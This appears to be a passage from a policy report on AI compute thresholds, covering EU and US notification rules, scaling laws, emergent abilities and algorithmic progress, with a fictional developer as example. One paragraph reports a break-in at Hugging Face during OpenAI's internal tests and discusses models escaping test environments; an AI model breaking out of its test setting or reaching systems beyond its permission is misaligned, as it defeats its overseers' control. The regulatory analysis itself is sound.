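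The compute threshold here is a way to get better information. A regulator who knows only that a run will use 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP can say little about network intrusion, whereas Tarn's engineers have seen the results of their earlier models and know what they intend to train for. Their forecast may still be wrong, and a single forecast of 60% is hard to refute. But over several years, a regulator with many such forecasts could check whether the events that companies gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

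Published estimates of this kind are hard to find, and the public material is mostly about how to make them. The research organisation METR (2025) has written a template framework for companies to adapt, which includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. The digital-policy site CADE, in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed methods, including combining companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. A combined figure could encourage companies to be frank because it wouldn't reveal which of them is closest to the next tier, but for the same reason it would do little to help a regulator decide which company to visit first.

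After the forecast, Measure 1.2 has signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose and justify in the framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access to the model, what tools it can use or how much compute it uses per answer. A signatory can therefore commit to new tests when inference compute rises, even though the Act's threshold does not take inference into account.

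The choice of trigger affects how long a model trains between tests. If a company tests the model at 10^25 FLOP and again at every doubling, the last test in the run of 2.7 × 10^26 would come at 1.6 × 10^26, on about day 53 of 90. The rest of the run, more than a third of it, would go untested. Testing every two weeks would avoid that gap but miss most of the early doublings. Under either trigger, these are only the lighter tests. The company must complete the full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, and again after certain later changes.

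### The first months of enforcement

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected companies that were already training or planning such a model to notify it within two weeks of that date. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. A few days before its enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, plus a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, which they said no one was responsible for doing.

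The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and reports that one set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests concerned models that companies already offer. As far as public reports show, the Commission has not yet pursued anyone for failing to give notice of a training run.

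The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests raises the harder legal question of whether the Act applies before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, and that some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that the rules wouldn't apply during testing, but would if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty as of mid-October.

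The official's reading might let the Commission act after an escape, but it wouldn't require developers to give notice before training, because the Act would start to apply only when a model got out of a test. The Commission's guidelines likewise refer to companies that plan to train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. On a narrow reading of the Act, a company could train a research model of any size without notifying the Commission if it never intended to release the model, as with the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

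On a broader reading, the law can cover a model that stays in-house, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might qualify. A model used only in experiments probably wouldn't. Until a court decides, the value of the EU's early notice depends to an uncomfortable degree on what a company says it intends to do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

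### American rules before and at release

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and in force for just under fifteen months, directed the U.S. Commerce Department to require companies to report ongoing and planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to report safety test results too, but only once they had a model to test.

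The order also required anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second to report its existence, location and total computing power. The example cluster of 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, exactly meets that threshold. From the two kinds of report, a government would have learned of the cluster and then of the plan for using it. Both were required whether or not the company meant to sell the resulting model.

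In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information quarterly, including for runs that a company planned to begin within six months. Tarn's run would have first appeared in the reports in month 14. The department never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would also have imposed duties before training began. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, would first have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

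SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute level but imposes much lighter duties. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because intended compute counts, the definition covers a company even when its training run is only half finished.

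Meeting that definition creates few duties before a model is released, however. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and follow it. The framework must cover matters such as the security of unreleased weights, but it applies to the whole company and doesn't give notice of any particular training run. The report on an individual model is due when the company deploys it. These large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summaries are the only regular disclosure that can reach officials before the public has access to a model.

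New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Large developers also have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration gives officials a list of the companies that might start a large training run, but not the dates when they will start.

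| Rule | Compute level | Due before training | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 | Notice with a compute estimate; from signatories, a framework with a forecast of the next risk tier | Tests during training, full risk assessment before release, incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports on planned training, its security and large computing clusters | Safety test results, protection of the weights |
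| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Nothing on the individual run; large developers publish a general framework | Report at release, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Nothing on the individual run; large developers register and publish a framework | Report at release, incident reports within 72 hours |

The American state laws would therefore have done little to help Tarn's regulator in month 14. The developer can know the figure in any jurisdiction, because it is in the same planning document, but California, unlike the EU, doesn't require the developer to report it.

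### Who can check the figure?

All of these rules rely on the developer's own figure, so their value depends partly on what other people can see.

A cloud provider is in the best position to estimate a training run's compute, because it knows three of the four quantities in the hardware formula (the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use) and can estimate the utilisation. It also learns some of this before the run starts. A reservation of 100,000 chips for 90 days, for example, sets an approximate upper limit on the run's compute. But the provider doesn't know whether the customer will use the reservation to train one model, run 50 smaller experiments or answer users' questions. Developers that train in their own data centres have no such provider.

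Records of chip sales are less informative. Manufacturers' invoices and export licences can show roughly how many chips a company has bought, but companies also rent and resell chips. An invoice indicates the most computing a buyer could do with those chips in a given time, but not how the buyer used them.

Outside analysts who track data centres estimate computing capacity from power instead. If each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a site drawing 140 megawatts could hold 100,000 of them. Running at full speed for 90 days with 16-bit numbers, those chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations. The run in the example would use about a third of this capacity. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy the cluster for only 3.3 days at 35% utilisation, and an analyst who looks at a satellite image once a month could not pick it out. Developers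 can also spread one run over several sites.

Limits of this kind are better for clearing small developers than for catching large ones. Fewer than about 640 such chips can't perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, even with 8-bit numbers and no idle time, and a site with that many chips needs less than one megawatt. A regulator can safely ignore a company that has no larger site and doesn't rent computing power. But if a company has 100,000 chips, almost any figure it declares is physically possible.

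A regulator needs the developer's records to check an individual run, and can use them to compare the results of the two methods. Suppose the billing records show enough chip-hours for 2.7 × 10^26 operations, but the developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10^25. More than 85% of the computation is then unexplained. It may have gone to legitimate uses, such as experiments, inference for existing products, or auxiliary models that the Commission lets developers leave out. But the regulator can now ask about a specific discrepancy, and the company would have to falsify several sets of records consistently to conceal a second model.

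The EU has the legal power to make such a comparison. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine developers for false answers. But the comparison depends on records of a run that has at least begun. Before then, the only evidence of a developer's intentions may be an internal document and a reservation for chips, and the people most likely to notice a false estimate are the engineers who made the real one. Mätzler notes that the Commission's AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. That channel may be the office's best source on undeclared runs.

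## How well does training compute predict what a model will be able to do?

Suppose a regulator has confirmed that the training run for Tarn's next model will use 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. She can predict fairly accurately how well the model will guess the next word of a text. She can predict its average score across many tests less accurately, and she can infer very little from the compute figure alone about whether it will be able to break into a company network.

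### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting one token after another. The loss on each prediction is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this loss over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because even a perfect reader couldn't always guess how a sentence will continue.

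Loss falls with training compute along a regular curve. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

loss = floor + a × C^−b.

C is the training compute, and the floor is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Researchers estimate a, b and the floor from completed training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^−b.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, b is 0.15, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.93, which is 0.23 above the floor. Ten times more compute multiplies that gap by about 0.71, reducing it to 0.16, so the loss falls to 1.86. Another factor of ten lowers the loss to about 1.82. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (e^−loss) rises from 14.5% to 15.5% and then to 16.3%. Each improvement is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute.

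Kaplan and colleagues made this idea influential with the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss followed such curves as model size, data and compute grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

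The constants in the example are close to those Hoffmann and colleagues published in the best-known version of the law. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found errors in that fit and estimated that the floor is closer to 1.8.

Models trained with equal compute can therefore have different losses. Developers now often depart from Hoffmann's proportions on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A larger model trained with the same compute would probably have had a lower loss.

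The overall relationship is still close. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower losses. But nobody has derived the scaling law from first principles, and Heim and Koessler warn that the pattern in past runs may not continue.

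### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous ability may help a model predict only a small fraction of it. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from writing about network intrusion, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This large improvement would lower the average by only 0.002, compared with 0.07 from ten times more compute in the example above, so an engineer watching the loss curve would see nothing unusual.

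Ganguli and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall performance improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear without warning. One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. OpenAI trained all of them on the same amount of text, so the full model took about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version.

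Their paper also points out that people can give a language model almost any input, so its developer doesn't know which abilities to look for. Better curves wouldn't solve this, because Tarn can't plot a trend for a skill that nobody has thought of testing. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was awkward for policy, because predictable overall improvement gives companies a reason to invest in larger models whose particular abilities they can't foresee.

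More compute can even make a model worse at a task. Heim and Koessler cite tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these tests, performance improved again with still larger models.

### Are sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is the MMLU exam, on which models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

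Researchers have also tried to measure how abrupt an improvement is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, describes two indicators proposed with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. "Linearity" measures how steadily a score rises with scale, and "breakthroughness" measures how far the improvement is confined to the largest models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how the models are scored. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model rates the right option above all the others. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct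 answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The effect is easy to reproduce. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is p^10 for a ten-token answer and p^50 for a 50-token answer.

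| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully correct | Fifty-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily down the table, but the last column stays almost at zero until accuracy per token reaches 0.95, then rises sharply. The real relationship is less regular, because mistakes tend to cluster and a model may correct some of them.

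Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case about measurement, but it doesn't settle the matter for governance, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps into a company's network hasn't got in, and a nerve agent recipe with one wrong step may produce nothing dangerous. A smooth improvement in a model can therefore cause a sudden change in risk. If an attack takes 50 independent steps and the model's reliability at each step rises from 0.95 to 0.99, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 8% to about 61%.

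The same test score can also be alarming for one kind of harm and fairly reassuring for another, depending on whether an attacker can try again. At an 11% success rate, an intruder who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of getting in at least once. An attacker who needs rare materials and a month of laboratory work for each attempt would need a much more reliable model.

The reply does offer a better way to forecast. If accuracy per step improves smoothly, an evaluator can follow it while the success rate for the whole task is still near zero. Heim and Koessler accept this in principle but add that finding the right continuous measure is a complex problem. Small errors in the per-step forecast also compound over many steps. If an evaluator forecasts an accuracy of 0.97 per step, give or take 0.02, her forecast of the success rate for a 50-step attack runs from 8% to 61%.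 That range is too wide for Tarn to decide whether it needs a new safeguard.

### Compute and test scores

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares many models' training compute with their scores on two difficult tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat random guessing on it, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which has hard competition problems, the rise was about 17 points, but individual models lay further from the trend.

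A forecaster with only the smaller models' GPQA scores could not have predicted how larger models would do, because those scores were no better than guessing and did not rise with compute. Above 10^24 FLOP of training compute, she could have predicted the average score reasonably well, but not necessarily the score of a particular model.

A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen, also of Epoch AI, predicted scores for models with ten times more compute than those used to fit the trend. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points. Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that compute does not reliably predict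 performance on individual tasks. A regulator worried about network intrusion needs to predict performance on an individual task, probably one with few published scores.

Epoch AI describes general ability as strongly correlated with training compute, whereas Erben and colleagues call the correlation with combined scores weak. Both can be right, because the strength of a correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose scores rise by 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and individual models typically lie 10 points above or below the trend. Compute then accounts for about a third of the variation in scores if the models are spread evenly between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, but only about 3% if their compute differs by no more than a factor of three. Compute is therefore much more useful for telling small models from very large ones than for ranking the leading models.

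Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so a simple correlation overstates the effect of compute. Denain found that recent models beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The data are also thinnest for the models that matter most to regulators. Denain's trend leaves out OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also notes that compute figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones.

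Data from a second study for the Joint Research Centre show how large the exceptions can be. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) collected scores for 33 models on four tests. The table below shows four of the models. The compute figures are estimates from the formula 6 × P × D, using the developers' published numbers, which include about 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama models and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval tests short computer programs.

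| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 47% | 11% | 25% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 68% | 34% | 37% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% |

Within the Llama family, scores rise with compute on every test. But Qwen2.5 was trained with about a fifth of the compute used for the largest Llama model and scored 15 points higher on MATH Level 5. By Denain's slope, a model like Llama would need about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP to match that score, or 36 times what Alibaba used for pre-training. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Differences in training data and methods presumably explain Qwen2.5's higher MATH score. Release dates can't explain it, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5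 only two months after Meta released Llama 3.1.

One pair of models isn't enough to establish how large such errors usually are. Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe their data as a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Testing mistakes like this one cause some of the scatter around any trend.

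Hobbhahn and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on the four tests that captures the most variation between models. That single combination captured 69% of the variation, which means that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The figure does not measure the effect of compute, though readers could easily mistake it for that. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that predicting capability from scaling laws is "still elusive".

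### From ability to risk

A regulator who could perfectly forecast Tarn's test scores still wouldn't know how much harm the model will do. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, criticised compute thresholds for this and several other reasons in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in these rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

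According to the summary, the compute figure leaves out much of what determines risk, such as the contents of the training data, the developer's safety work, and the setting in which people use the model. If Tarn trains its model to refuse requests for help with intrusions, or later removes that training, the compute figure will hardly change. Companies might also design models to stay just under a threshold instead of making them safer, and regulators might spend their time on large models that do little harm.

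Heim and Koessler note that greater ability may even make some failures less likely, because more capable models can be more accurate and harder to trick into misbehaving. But people also rely on these models more, so the remaining failures matter more. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

Uncertainty also builds up from one link to the next. If the errors at each link are unrelated, the correlations multiply. As an invented example, suppose the correlation is 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and ability, and 0.5 between ability and risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38, so compute accounts for about 14% of the variation in risk. Measuring compute better would barely improve predictions of risk, because most of the uncertainty comes from the last link.

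Cohere's evidence that compute is a poor guide to ability is more mixed. The summary cites Llama 3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But parameter count measures a model's size rather than its training compute. Training Falcon on about 3.5 trillion tokens took only about five times as much compute as training Llama 3 8B. The comparison is still evidence against compute as a predictor, but much weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

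### A crude first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of this, and cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they object that she misjudges what a threshold is for. In their two-step arrangement, crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and tests. It therefore has to exclude most of the harmless models and include most of the ones that could be dangerous, but it doesn't have to measure risk.

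One of Cohere's own examples supports them. The summary mentions low birth weight as a threshold that works because it is clearly related to harm. But many babies under the usual limit of 2,500 grams are healthy, and doctors use the limit to decide which babies need closer attention, without choosing a treatment from the weight alone.

Test scores support this limited use fairly well. A filter separates small models from very large ones, and compute is most informative when the difference in size is that large. Models far below 10^24 FLOP mostly failed GPQA Diamond, so a regulator with limited staff could reasonably have ignored them in early 2025. Compute is much less useful for deciding which of two leading models needs the stricter safeguards, but Heim and Koessler don't want to use it for that.

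The filter is weakest close to the threshold. Qwen2.5 72B's pre-training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the largest Llama's is well above it, so the rule would select only the Llama model, which did worse on two of the four tests and at most slightly better on the others. Counting post-training or synthetic data might put Qwen over the threshold too. Including a harmless model wastes some testing, but a dangerous model that the filter misses might not be tested until people are already using it.

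Erben and colleagues, who include Heim and so are not an independent voice, answer Hooker point by point. She objects that neither the American nor the European threshold has a clear scientific justification. They reply that regulators should explain their reasoning openly and say how the number may change. They propose using the number to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of treating it as a fixed level of danger, which in 2025 meant raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. For smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable, they rely on a separate power in the AI Act that lets the Commission designate a model because of its capabilities or impact.

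They also suggest using the relationship in reverse, so that if a model performs far better than its declared compute would suggest, the regulator investigates whether the developer under-reported it. This would catch some false declarations, but it would also cast suspicion on efficient developers. For example, Qwen2.5's mathematics score alone would suggest that its developer had hidden more than 95% of its compute.

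The designation power is a sensible way to cover small but capable models. But a regulator can use it only if she has some reason to think a model is capable. For a model trained with an ordinary amount of compute, that reason will usually be a test result, which comes too late to give her the advance notice that made compute attractive.

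## What has loosened the link between training compute and capability?

Seven and a half months after releasing Qwen2.5 72B, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this pair to check a much broader trend, that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. Since late 2024, developers have also got better at improving a model after the large training run and at building on models others have trained.

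### Cheaper training

Researchers usually express this progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement falls threefold in a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what took 3 × 10^25 a year earlier, so its "effective compute" is 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI estimates that the compute requirement falls by a factor of two to five each year.

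Estimates of the general rate differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The lowest, about three times a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability and fitted the formula

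ability = k × ln(C) + b.

C is training compute, k is the ability that extra compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

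The estimate of six is uncertain. It would be four with only the Llama 2 models and 20 with only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 and aren't sure why Llama 3.1 is so different.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gets much higher figures with a simpler method. For each score on an index of ten tests, the team draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. These figures include post-training and distillation (training one model on a stronger one's outputs), whereas the 2024 paper covered only pre-training and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models.

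If a capability first needs 10^26 FLOP, and the requirement falls r-fold each year, it reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 1/log10(r) years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Test scores of leading models, without distilled ones | about 6× | 1.3 years |
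| MIRI, median | Cheapest models to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | about 60× | 0.6 years |

The MIRI figures describe catching up, which means repeating with less compute what a leading developer has already done. A regulator needs this number to know how long a threshold will last, but it is the least reliable of the three. The rates for individual scores run from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, because some of the trend lines are fitted to only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author left them out and got estimates of 44 and 16 times a year, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known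 tests, and that newer models partly make up for less training by using more compute per answer. These objections are harder to answer. Still, the critic agreed that three times a year is too low for catching up. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability, across all training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At the ends of that range, a tenfold drop would take about three years or seven months.

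Some of this progress may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to developers replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, and adopting the balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this is right, developers who only do small runs gain less from new methods than the yearly averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better with less compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains more of the recent progress.

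Regulators still get a first warning of a new general ability when training needs less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A new general ability will therefore usually appear first in a run far above a fixed threshold, and the developer of that run has to notify the regulator. Developers who reproduce the ability two years later may not have to, because they may need less compute than the threshold.

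*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card with a peak of 10^14 operations a second, run at 35% utilisation, performs about 10^21 operations in a year. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, a year on one such card would be enough in about five years if the compute required falls tenfold each year, and in more than ten years if it falls threefold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

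### GPT-5 and training after the large run

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks.

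Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the looser link to post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve performance by scaling up post-training, mainly by training models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies with the test.

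OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it used modest compute for GPT-5 partly because it was under competitive pressure to release the model soon. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and a larger model would have needed more time and experiments in post-training, and more suitable training data than OpenAI had.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. A developer planning a similar model today would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California. A regulator could easily misread the European notice and expect a weaker model because the new run was smaller than the last one. The fictional company Tarn would give notice in month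 14, when its engineers settle the planned compute, but much of the improvement would come from post-training between months 24 and 27, and even the engineers may not be able to predict how large that improvement will be.

Gains that require so little extra compute can't continue for long. When post-training accounts for 1% of a model's compute, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. But on one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it again would double any total that includes both. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5.

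That forecast is hard to check because there are few good public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's data, which run to May 2026, give no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A regulator that can demand these figures now has information that outside researchers mostly have to guess.

Developers can count post-training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of reinforcement learning, including the 32 chips that ran a second model to score the answers. Its total for the large model is still partly an estimate, because it uses utilisation measured on the small one.

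### More computation per answer

A developer or user can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of compute on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then have a capability that would otherwise need a run of 10^26, and its developer would never have had to notify anyone.

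Whether using a thousand times more compute per answer is affordable depends on how many answers people need. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in Chinchilla's proportions, which gives it about 90 billion parameters. A 1,000-token answer normally takes about 1.8 × 10^14 operations, so the thousandfold increase brings it to 1.8 × 10^17. That would take one H100-class chip about nine minutes at 35% utilisation. A company serving a million such answers a day would need roughly 6,000 chips running constantly, so it might prefer to train a larger model. The cost would be very small for an intruder who wants one working plan.

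Barnett points out that dangerous tasks might need so much inference compute that they could run only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. That would limit the problem for long research projects but not for harms that need only a few good answers. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

One proposed remedy is to count inference when calculating whether a model meets the threshold. Before training, however, a developer doesn't know how much compute customers will let the model use per query in two years' time, and different customers will choose differently. A rule could require the developer to assume a generous amount, but whether the model met the threshold would then depend mostly on that assumption.

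### Borrowing from an existing model

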